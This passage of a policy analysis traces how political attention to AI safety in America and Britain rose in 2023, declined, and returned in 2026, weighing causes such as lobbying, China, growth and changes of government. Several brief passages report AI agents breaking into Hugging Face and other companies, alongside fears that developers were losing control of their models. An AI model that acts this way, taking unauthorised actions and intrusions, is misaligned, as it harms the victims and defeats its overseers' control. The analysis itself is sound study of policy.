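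None of this would slow the development of more capable models, and Wiblin considers slowing it essential. He doubts that Congress will override a veto of a law to do that unless AI causes another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation. He wants people to draft laws now so that they are ready in the weeks after such a shock.

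## What do counts of attention, money, staff and laws show?

The yearly figures peak in different years. Of the years with data, 2023 had the most witnesses at congressional hearings on AI and, narrowly, the most Americans worried about it. US states passed the most AI laws in 2025, and Britain promised the most money for testing models in 2026. Nearly all these figures cover AI in general, so they are only a rough guide to interest in catastrophic risk, and are even less reliable as a guide to the AI-safety community's influence.

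Empty cells are years without a comparable figure.

| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of speeches mentioning AI, 33 parliaments | | | 1.06% | | | 1.70% (to April) |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide, first count | | 1,247 | 2,175 | | | |
| The same, revised count | | | 1,557 | 1,889 | | |
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | | 18 | 131 | | 102 | |
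| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | |
| Organisations lobbying Washington on AI | | 158 | 458 | 648 | | |
| Budget of the American testing body | | | | Up to $10m | | About $10m |
| Budget of the British testing body | | | About £50m | About £50m | About £66m | About £66m, plus £120m promised |
| State AI laws, higher count | | | 49 | 131 | 150 | |
| State AI laws, lower count | | | | 99 | 144 | |
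| Federal AI regulations | | | 25 | 59 | 58 | |
| New binding duties on frontier developers in America, Britain and the EU | None | None | US federal reporting | EU | California, New York | Illinois |

### Counting speeches and mentions

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of mentions of extinction or superintelligence in the Congressional Record or in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. The available counts cover AI in general.

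The best-known count of mentions of AI in the world's legislatures comes from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 1,247 mentions for 2022 and 2,175 for 2023. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, a rise of 21%. Comparing the 2024 figure with the earlier edition's figure for 2023 would instead show a fall of 13% and a peak in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit.

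Totals also depend on how mentions are counted. An older count of the Congressional Record, described in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), included each event only once, however many speakers raised AI, and excluded the abbreviation "AI".

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, instead measured the share of speeches containing words connected with AI and automation, a measure that doesn't rise just because a parliament sits for longer. In about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the British and American ones, that share grew by 60% between 2023 and early 2026. They deliberately searched for a wide range of words, so some of those speeches are probably about older kinds of automation. They pooled all 33 countries, and their data end three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also left out upper houses and committee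 hearings, so their count misses much of the discussion of extinction in London and Washington.

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence at least three times in under four weeks early in 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, called it the most pressing issue facing humanity and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, from Labour, opened a debate on an international moratorium and also thanked ControlAI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Then Luciana Berger asked ministers when they expected superintelligence to arrive, and Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, record of 3 February). A count of mentions would include his answer as well.

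A rise in mentions of superintelligence would therefore partly measure ControlAI's own work. It would be fair evidence that the group can get its subject discussed, but the same speeches would not be evidence of independent pressure on ministers.

Counts of mentions also include dismissals. Christina Montgomery of IBM told one of Chuck Schumer's forums that she didn't think AI was an existential risk, Roll Call reported, and a word search would count her alongside Yoshua Bengio. Other remarks are hard to classify. In June 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a House hearing a clip from *The Matrix* in which people fight a rogue AI army. He then moved straight on to China, which he said was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he feared the technology would be used to watch and suppress Americans (U.S. Congress, 2025). It's hard to say whether his remarks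 count as concern about losing control of AI.

Counts of news coverage have similar problems. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that the share of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after the chatbot's release. Words of warning became up to three times as common. But the paper's list of dangers included crime and deception, so an article about a student cheating might count.

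### What politicians say about AI

Close reading can distinguish worry from dismissal, but it is slow. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. That is a small part of what Congress heard, since 131 witnesses appeared at AI hearings in 2023 alone.

*When Politicians Talk AI* compares debates in the United States, Singapore, the European Union and Switzerland before and after ChatGPT. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four. It was mainly about ethics and regulation, but American politicians emphasised defence. By mid-2025 the race with China was "the dominant congressional concern" about AI, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). R Street favours free markets, and its analyst had testified at three recent hearings, so he had taken part in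 the debate he was describing.

*What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to score the public statements of members of Congress and found that about 20 of the 535 members, or less than 4%, took AGI seriously. Most of the others had China in mind when they discussed AI. The scores are rough, and the method can't detect members who are worried but haven't said so publicly.

Meetings and documents can also give different impressions. Schumer devoted a whole forum to doomsday scenarios, but Roll Call found that his road map of May 2024 mentioned existential risk only once. Representative Ted Lieu told Roll Call, in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), that he was still concerned about existential risk, but by then he had grown more cautious about legislation. A survey of opinions in Congress would have shown no change in his views, even though he had become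 less certain to vote for a law.

Chueri and Törnberg found that, in speeches about AI and work, governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour investment in it, after adjusting for country, year and type of party. This may help explain why Labour promised binding rules in opposition but published a plan for growth six months after taking office. The study can't show that being in government causes the difference, but this is plausible because ministers have to answer for the economy.

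The mix of witnesses at congressional AI hearings also changed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies supplied 27% of witnesses in 2023–2024 and 37% in 2025, while academics' share fell from 25% to 15%. The share from a mixed category that includes campaigners and think tanks rose from 33% to 38%. The AI-safety community's experts could be in any of these three groups, so the community's share is unknown.

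### Worry about AI and votes

The best American polling series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, after ChatGPT and the open letters. It was still 50% in June 2025, when Washington had been removing AI rules for months. The decline since 2023 is too small to mean much, so a fall in public concern can't explain the turn against regulation. However, Pew's question is about daily life, and a person might answer "concerned" because of job losses or fake videos.

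Britain has a shorter series. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies, asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. In 2022–2023, 62% chose laws and regulation, rising to 72% two years later. The British and American questions are too different to compare how worried the two publics are, but voters in neither country were asking for lighter rules while their governments moved in that direction.

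However, few people rank AI as their top issue (only 3% chose AI data centres in NBC's October 2026 poll), so politicians could ignore public distrust of AI for a long time.

### Lobbyists, grants and testing budgets

OpenSecrets, which tracks political money in Washington, counted 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022, 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. The count includes every organisation that reported lobbying on AI, whether for stricter rules, against them or for a research grant, so it measures how many interests were involved. A RAND scientist with a licensing plan faced far more competition for a staffer's time in early 2024 than in early 2023. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying also rose, from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

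Philanthropic grants are harder to compare by year because they are made in large sums that cover several years' work. Open Philanthropy's grants to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2021 were nearly twice as large as those it gave RAND in 2023. Judged by its biggest grants to think tanks, the community was stronger in 2021, when hardly anyone in government was discussing extinction. The 2021 grants probably paid for some of the access the community had in 2023, so funding is better treated as an early sign of influence than as a measure of it.

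Britain raised its AI testing institute's budget in 2025 and promised more money after the incidents of 2026, while the American institute's budget barely changed. By this measure, the community's influence in London was highest in 2026, and its influence in Washington never rose enough to have a peak. But the British institute also works on crime and cyberattacks, so not all of the extra money is for the risks that most worry the community.

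### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its founders believed governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. They also planned to tell officials openly that they worried about extinction, which many groups in Washington avoided doing.

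Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years and ran eight briefings in Congress, a former employee writes in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. Three offices accepted its changes to draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more powers. Representative Tom Kean, whom it had endorsed, later questioned AI companies in words that resembled its candidate survey. But the former employee writes that "we don't really know" whether all this had an impact.

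The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025. Its director, Green-Lowe, announced that it would have to shut within 30 days unless new donors came forward, and not enough did. In the Center's last normal week, a colleague finished estimating what its proposed law would cost the government and companies, according to the Center's *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

Some of the causes were internal. The Center hired too quickly, its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. The former employee also blames funders, who set a very high standard for advocacy because a clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* puts advocacy at less than 3% of AI-safety funding and estimates that the field had at least three governance researchers for every advocate. The author was asking readers to donate to advocacy, so had an interest in making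 it look neglected. Even so, people who knew the funders persuaded the author that the Center's own mistakes had mattered more than its staff first thought.

ControlAI was growing fast when the Center closed, so the closure doesn't show that the community was collapsing in Washington. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices, writes Andrea Miotti (2026) in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. About half the British politicians who met the group without already supporting it went on to sign its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for licensing, so ControlAI's better results don't prove that it was better at lobbying. Donors had moved towards public campaigning, and by 2026 towards elections, while the main organisation doing the more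 technical work of drafting strict federal laws had closed.

### More laws, few of them about frontier AI

State legislatures passed 49 AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and 150 in 2025, according to the next edition. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 99 for 2024 and 144 for 2025. Both counts rose from 2024 to 2025, Stanford's by 15% and MultiState's by 45%. Stanford's researchers include a law only if its final text contains the words "artificial intelligence", so their count omits some relevant laws and includes many that have nothing to do with catastrophe.

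Only two state laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put safety duties on frontier developers. Others dealt with companion chatbots or sexual deepfakes. Montana passed an act protecting people's right to use computing power "without undue government restriction", which is nearly the opposite of what the community wanted.

The number of federal AI regulations is an even worse guide, because it includes orders that reverse earlier policy. Stanford HAI counted 59 regulations in 2024, under Joe Biden, and 58 in 2025, when Donald Trump took office. It counts presidential orders as regulations, and its examples for 2025 include the order in which Trump told agencies to undo Biden's work.

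Judged by the bills proposed, 2026 would be the most ambitious year. Lawmakers in both the US and the UK proposed banning superintelligence that year, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

Binding duties on frontier developers are the narrowest and most useful measure. Britain has never had any. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing the risks of the most powerful ones, began to apply on 2 August 2025. In America, Trump ended the federal reporting duty on 20 January 2025, and California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. For the more than eleven months between, no American law required developers to tell anyone about catastrophic risks from their models, although more states adopted such duties in 2025 than in any other year.

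### Three possible peak years

The year when American interest in AI safety was highest depends on the measure. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings peaked in 2023 and was 22% lower in 2025, while the number of state AI laws peaked in 2025, at three times the 2023 figure. Both counts are accurate, but part of the gap between the peaks arises because committees can call witnesses within weeks of a shock like ChatGPT, while a law may take two years to write, amend and pass.

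The community's influence peaked in 2024 if we count only rules that it had asked for and that companies across the country had to obey. The reporting duty in Biden's order began in late January 2024, 90 days after he signed it, and lasted almost exactly a year. No company had to report anything during 2023, the year usually given as the peak.

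## Which causes best explain the rise and the decline?

The rise of 2023 is easier to explain than the decline. ChatGPT made officials anxious about a technology they didn't understand, and the AI-safety community had people and proposals ready. The decline had different causes in the two capitals. In Washington, organised opponents had weakened support for new rules by the middle of 2024, and Donald Trump then ended the one binding federal duty on frontier developers. In London, ministers kept paying for safety tests but wanted investment more than a law. Competition with China, fading novelty and the community's own mistakes also contributed, though people who emphasise any one of these overstate its effect.

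### Three theories of political attention

The political scientist John Kingdon set out his theory of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the theory applies when people can see the same situation in more than one way, as they can with AI. Kingdon describes three separate streams: problems that need attention, policies that could address them, and politics. Occasionally a window opens in which somebody can join all three, but most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist already.

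If Kingdon is right, 2023 should have produced a short burst of policy based on existing proposals. That fits Joe Biden's executive order, whose threshold of 10^26 operations was in Jeff Alstott's testimony six weeks earlier. A new problem should also change little while the politics are unfavourable, as happened in Washington after the breaches of 2026. But the theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, because an observer can say a policy window was open whenever a policy passes. It needs separate evidence that the window was open, such as a change in what politicians said before they acted.

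Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, explained why Americans lose interest in problems that remain unsolved. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle, and it has five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public has barely noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People learn that a real solution would be expensive and would take benefits away from somebody.
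4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem enters a long twilight in which attention returns now and then.

Downs thought that institutions founded during the period of alarm almost always survive after public interest fades, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than it did before. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his theory and found that governments reorganise most during or just after the peak of public concern, and that later reorganisations typically replace the original bodies with successors.

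Both testing institutes fit this pattern well. They date from November 2023, three months after worry about AI peaked in the Pew Research Center's polls, and the American one has since been renamed twice. But survival can be temporary. The government replaced Downs's own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity set up for America's "War on Poverty", in 1975 and closed its successor in 1981.

Downs's account is less helpful in explaining who lost interest. He expected the public to turn away first, but in Pew's polls Americans' concern about AI barely fell between 2023 and 2025. The people who stopped worrying, or at least stopped voicing their worries, were mostly in government.

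The third theory concerns sudden disasters. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most change which issues dominate a field of policy. These events can also mobilise interest groups, which then try to expand the issue or contain it. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

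On Birkland's theory, AI safety should lose attention without an accident and regain it after one. That describes 2026 fairly well. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, found members of both parties floating proposals in September, amid fears that developers were losing control of their models. Campaigners tried to expand the issue from hacking to extinction, while Trump tried to contain it. But the theory can't explain 2023, when the main event was the launch of a popular product, or the spring of 2026, when officials reacted to what Anthropic's Mythos model could do before the public had heard of any breach.

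### Changes of government

If elections caused the decline, policy should have changed soon after each handover and moved towards what the winner had promised. Trump promised in December 2023 to repeal Biden's order and did so on his first day back in office, which fits both predictions. Kamala Harris, who had announced the American institute, would almost certainly have kept the reporting duty for a while.

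But Washington's mood had changed well before Trump won. By the end of July 2024, Ted Lieu had grown wary of new laws, Chuck Schumer had put innovation first in his roadmap, and Biden's Commerce Department had advised against restricting open models. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before the election. All of these officials were Democrats or worked for one. Some may have become cautious because they expected Trump to win, but that wouldn't explain why a Democratic governor vetoed a bill from a Democratic legislature.

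This explanation fits Britain even less well. In July 2024 Labour, which had promised to legislate, replaced the Conservatives, who had refused to, so the election should have brought a law closer. That December, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) still saw Britain as an exception to the general decline, because Labour seemed to be keeping the Conservatives' commitments on safety. Labour did keep the commitment to the institute, but its promised bill was already slipping and never appeared.

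The revival does not line up with a change of government either. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 with little apparent interest in AI, and made it a priority only in the autumn. Trump was president both when federal officials dropped the subject of AI safety and when it returned to the top of American politics. Who governs seems to affect what a government does about AI much more than it affects how much people discuss AI.

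### Lobbying

Lobbying should matter most where a rule would cost companies a lot, and the history of SB 1047 supports this. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American testing institute in August 2024 with the industry's campaign against SB 1047. Companies were happy to help shape the tests, but much of the industry fought even a narrow law about the largest developers. California and New York later settled for weaker laws.

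The same opponents could also organise faster in later fights, as Leicht predicted in 2024, because they now knew one another and had tested their arguments. Marc Andreessen, whose firm had opposed SB 1047, later helped fund Leading the Future. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws openly took the lobbyists' side.

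Yet concern about AI returned in 2026, when the industry had more money in politics than ever before. Despite their spending, the companies had already lost the ban they wanted on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. By 2026 they also faced organised opponents. *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (Urwin, 2026) describes two funds started by former members of Congress to support stricter rules, partly because of fears about jobs, mental health and privacy. Lobbyists can weaken or stop a bill that few voters are following, but they can't do much about news that AI agents have broken into another company.

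The difference between the states and Congress is a second problem for the lobbying explanation. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, and about 150 became law. Few dealt with frontier models, but California and New York did pass binding duties. Washington had none, although the same companies lobbied in all three places.

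The structure of the legislatures may explain more of this difference than the amount of lobbying. California and New York each had one party in charge of both houses and the governor's office. A federal bill must get past the Senate filibuster and the president, which gives lobbyists more chances to stop it. The federal retreat also gave states a reason to act, and their laws then gave companies a reason to demand preemption. Lobbying can therefore help explain the lack of a federal law, but even without lobbying, Congress might not have passed one.

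In Britain there is little direct evidence of lobbying against the frontier bill.

### China and DeepSeek

People were using China as an argument against safety rules well before 2025. Critics of SB 1047 had warned that China would benefit if California slowed its own companies. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons through a problem before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI had released. A week later, the American chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

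DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. R1 can't have caused the repeal, which Trump had promised thirteen months earlier. Nor can it have caused Newsom's earlier veto or Keir Starmer's plan for AI and growth, published a week before R1. But it could have influenced JD Vance's speech in Paris three weeks later and the language of a "race" in Trump's action plan that July. Its link to OpenAI's lobbying is clearer, because in March the company told the administration that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrowing, and asked for protection from state laws.

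DeepSeek also made compute thresholds look less useful. The company built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it said used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order. So a model could alarm Washington while falling far below the level at which an American developer would have had to report it. Defenders of the threshold could reply that they had designed it to catch much more powerful models, and that an impressive model isn't necessarily dangerous.

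Rivalry with China should explain the decline better in Washington than in London, because British ministers were mainly competing with other countries for data centres, not trying to build better models than China. Yet London also shelved its AI law. In Washington, the rivalry also supported some safety work, including the weapons tests in Trump's action plan. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, even though the rivalry continued. DeepSeek probably gave opponents of regulation a better argument for a retreat that had already begun.

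### The need for growth

A weak economy can't by itself explain why Britain put growth first, because official figures at the time showed the economy shrinking in the second half of 2023, when Rishi Sunak hosted a safety summit. But the role ministers gave AI changed, from one promising industry among several in 2023 to a central part of Labour's plans by January 2025, when companies were also choosing where to build very expensive data centres.

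The desire for growth explains what stayed the same better than what changed. Sunak, Starmer and, as of the end of November 2026, Burnham had all declined to put binding safety duties on frontier developers. All three governments wanted AI investment, which fits the steady lack of a law. Concern about catastrophe doesn't fit it, because that concern rose, fell and rose again over those three years. But the desire for investment doesn't explain the speeches or the testing budget, which changed a good deal.

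The need for economic growth was less urgent in Washington. The American economy grew by nearly 3% in 2024, yet support for AI rules still weakened. The economic cost of slowing AI rose as investment grew, and the Council on Foreign Relations now calls AI the driving force of the American economy. Newsom's veto message suggests that worry about this cost also mattered in California.

### Novelty wore off and no disaster came

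Accelerationists have a simpler explanation, that the fears of 2023 didn't come true. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that the "doomer" story had been wrong. He argued that its proponents had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the best models performed about equally well. Brian Chau had made a similar point a year earlier, saying lawmakers had caught up with the evidence.

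Some of this is fair. Leicht, who thinks the risks are real, says some decision-makers left briefings more worried about AI-designed pathogens than the evidence justified. Policy groups usually qualified their warnings, but in a short meeting people remembered the frightening scenario. The groups then lost credibility when tests found little danger from existing models. The timing fits, because RAND published its experiment on planning biological attacks in January 2024, a few months before lawmakers' doubts became public.

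But most of the warnings in 2023 were about more powerful systems, so two years without a catastrophe did little to disprove them. The accelerationists' account is better at explaining what many politicians believed in 2024 and 2025 than at showing that they were right. If politicians had simply been following the evidence, the breaches of 2026 should also have changed Trump's position more than they did.

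Officials' unfamiliarity with AI was the kind of novelty that mattered most. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, argues that politicians in 2023 knew how little they understood and were grateful for expert help, so experts could add their views on risk when they explained the technology. After the Paris summit of February 2025, he thought this method was obsolete because politicians had learned something about AI and overestimated how much they knew. Anyone who wanted to brief them also had a public record, including a known position on SB 1047, which made them look like a lobbyist.

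This explanation fits Sunak well, since he met Ian Hogarth, Matt Clifford and the company heads just as he was forming his opinion. It fits ControlAI less well, since the group only began recruiting British politicians in late 2024 and still won plenty of support. Ordinary MPs and peers may still have been hearing the argument for the first time, while the ministers who decided whether to introduce a bill had heard it before.

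### The community's own choices

The community's ties to effective altruism helped its opponents, especially after the collapse of FTX and the OpenAI board crisis. But if those ties had been decisive, they should also have damaged the British institute, which people from the community helped to staff, and Labour gave the institute more money. Collin Burns's removal from the American center isn't clear evidence that the ties were decisive, because White House officials were reportedly worried about his links with Anthropic.

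Party ties mattered more. Leicht thinks the community ended up in the worst position in America, because Republicans punished AI safety for looking Democratic while Democrats did not identify with it enough to defend it. Few Democrats objected when Vance dismissed safety in Paris. Relying on Biden was a less obvious mistake than this suggests, since he was the president in 2023 and the community also worked with Republicans such as Mitt Romney. Republicans also disliked Biden's order mainly for sections that other groups had wanted. In Britain the association with Sunak did little harm, and Labour asked Clifford to write its growth plan. Depending on one party is most dangerous where the next party in power wants to undo what the last one did.

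Relying on insiders also left the community without much public support. Most people tell pollsters they favour AI safety rules, but Leicht points out that few name the subject as a priority. Two events in 2025 show the difference public support can make. Trump ended the reporting duty in January without a serious political fight, but that summer a much broader coalition defeated the proposed ban on state laws. The comparison isn't perfect, because a president can revoke an order alone while the ban needed votes in Congress. Still, only the ban threatened laws that large groups of voters cared about.

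It is hard to say whether talking about extinction helped or hurt the community's influence. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 made the subject respectable for Sunak and others, and ControlAI later recruited politicians while being open about its fear of extinction. But the idea is easy to mock, and talk of it annoyed critics who wanted action on present harms. Groups that didn't mention extinction are hard to use as a comparison because they usually asked for less.

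### How the participants' advice held up

Leicht warned the community in 2025 against changing its name without changing its proposals, because he thought politicians would soon notice that "AI security" meant the same thing as "AI safety". This fits what happened in the United States, where the testing institute's job became narrower when it lost the word "safety", but not in Britain, where the institute continued its research on loss of control under the new name. A sympathetic minister can use a new name to protect old work, but this is much harder to do under a hostile one.

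Leicht also advised against more fights over state laws and against alliances with opponents of data centres. The advice about states looks wrong, because SB 53 created the first binding duties on frontier developers in America since Trump's repeal. State laws did provoke the industry, however, which campaigned against Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's law. Opposition to data centres brought votes to politicians who may support AI rules, but hardly any of those voters mentioned catastrophe, so nobody knows how long their common interest with the safety community will last.

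In 2024 Leicht argued that the first policy window was too small for the community's ambitions. Strict rules imposed burdens immediately and brought benefits much later, so he thought the community should have concentrated on building institutions and saved binding rules until the dangers were more tangible. Both testing bodies have survived, which supports his advice about institutions. But neither can compel a company to do anything, and Trump still didn't support binding rules in 2026, when the dangers were tangible. If the community had followed Leicht's advice everywhere, it might have ended up with good institutes and no laws, which is roughly what Britain has.

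Leicht's forecast for 2026 was better. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), he expected deadlock before the midterms, a short window for legislation once the new Congress met, and another deadlock when the presidential primaries began in earnest. He also correctly expected Bores to lose. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he explained that both parties would feel unable to face another election without having acted on AI. Whether the window opens depends on events in 2027. He thought Trump would probably sign a compromise because a veto would embarrass Vance, but Trump's contempt for guardrails in September made that harder to believe.

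Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, names changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible causes of the decline, without choosing between them. She works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which published *Future Proof* in 2021, and is more interested in what to do next. Her suggestions are:

- make better arguments to officials and the public;
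- propose measures that honestly serve ministers' other aims, such as preparing for AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure;
- draft rules in advance, ready for when an incident revives interest.

British events in 2026 followed this closely. The institute had kept its expertise through the years of low interest because it was also useful for national security, and Burnham turned to it when the attacks came. Her advice on drafting rules has worked less well so far. A prepared text helps only if ministers want something like it, and the government rejected the bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had ready in September.

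Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, is more worried about what governments do while a policy window is open. In December 2025 he argued that policies made in a panic tend to be bad, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media*. His criticism could apply to the licensing proposals of 2023, which went from a Senate hearing to a one-page framework in four months and then stalled. But it doesn't apply to safety plans, incident reports or whistleblower protections, which lawmakers debated for more than a year before California adopted them in SB 53.

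In May, Frazier (2026) also wrote in *The End of the AI Binary* that the old argument between accelerationists and "doomers" had been transformed within days. The revival therefore came two months before the attack on Hugging Face, at a time when Mythos was already worrying the White House. But policymakers may turn their attention to a different problem from the one campaigners care about. In *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a forum post, the head of a think tank complains that Anthropic's Fable 5 model won brief attention while policymakers still worried about the wrong risks. Trump's June order, for example, covers hacking but not loss of control.

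### Comparing the causes

Within eight days in January 2025, Starmer published his growth plan, DeepSeek released R1 and Trump took office, so timing can't separate their effects on later events. The ratings below rely more on what had changed before then and on differences between Washington, London and the states.

| Cause | Evidence in Washington | Evidence in London | What remains confounded |
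|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's arrival, with experts and proposals ready | Strong for the rise | Strong for the rise | Famous scientists and company heads raised the same alarm |
| Change of government | Strong for the repeal of 2025, weak for the shift in 2024 | Weak, since Labour had promised a law | Trump's victory also brought technology investors into the White House |
| Industry lobbying | Strong for weaker bills, weak for the loss of attention | Weak | Congress rarely passes technology laws anyway |
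| Competition with China | Moderate after DeepSeek, weaker before | Weak | R1 appeared on the day Trump took office |
| The need for growth | Moderate | Strong for the missing law, weak for changes in attention | Ministers also feared Trump, and most of the investors were American |
| Fading novelty and no disaster | Moderate among politicians, weak among the public | Moderate among ministers | Lobbyists were also telling politicians that the fears were exaggerated |
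| Ties to effective altruism | Weak to moderate | Weak | The OpenAI board crisis also involved doubts about Sam Altman's honesty |
| Reliance on insiders and one party | Moderate | Weak for party, moderate for insiders | Biden could act without Congress, and Trump could undo it the same way |
| Claims about extinction | Unclear | Unclear, though ControlAI gained supporters | Groups that avoided the subject usually asked for less |
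| The models and incidents of 2026 | Strong for renewed attention, weak for binding rules | Strong for renewed attention and money | Company leaders and the British institute were warning governments at the same time |
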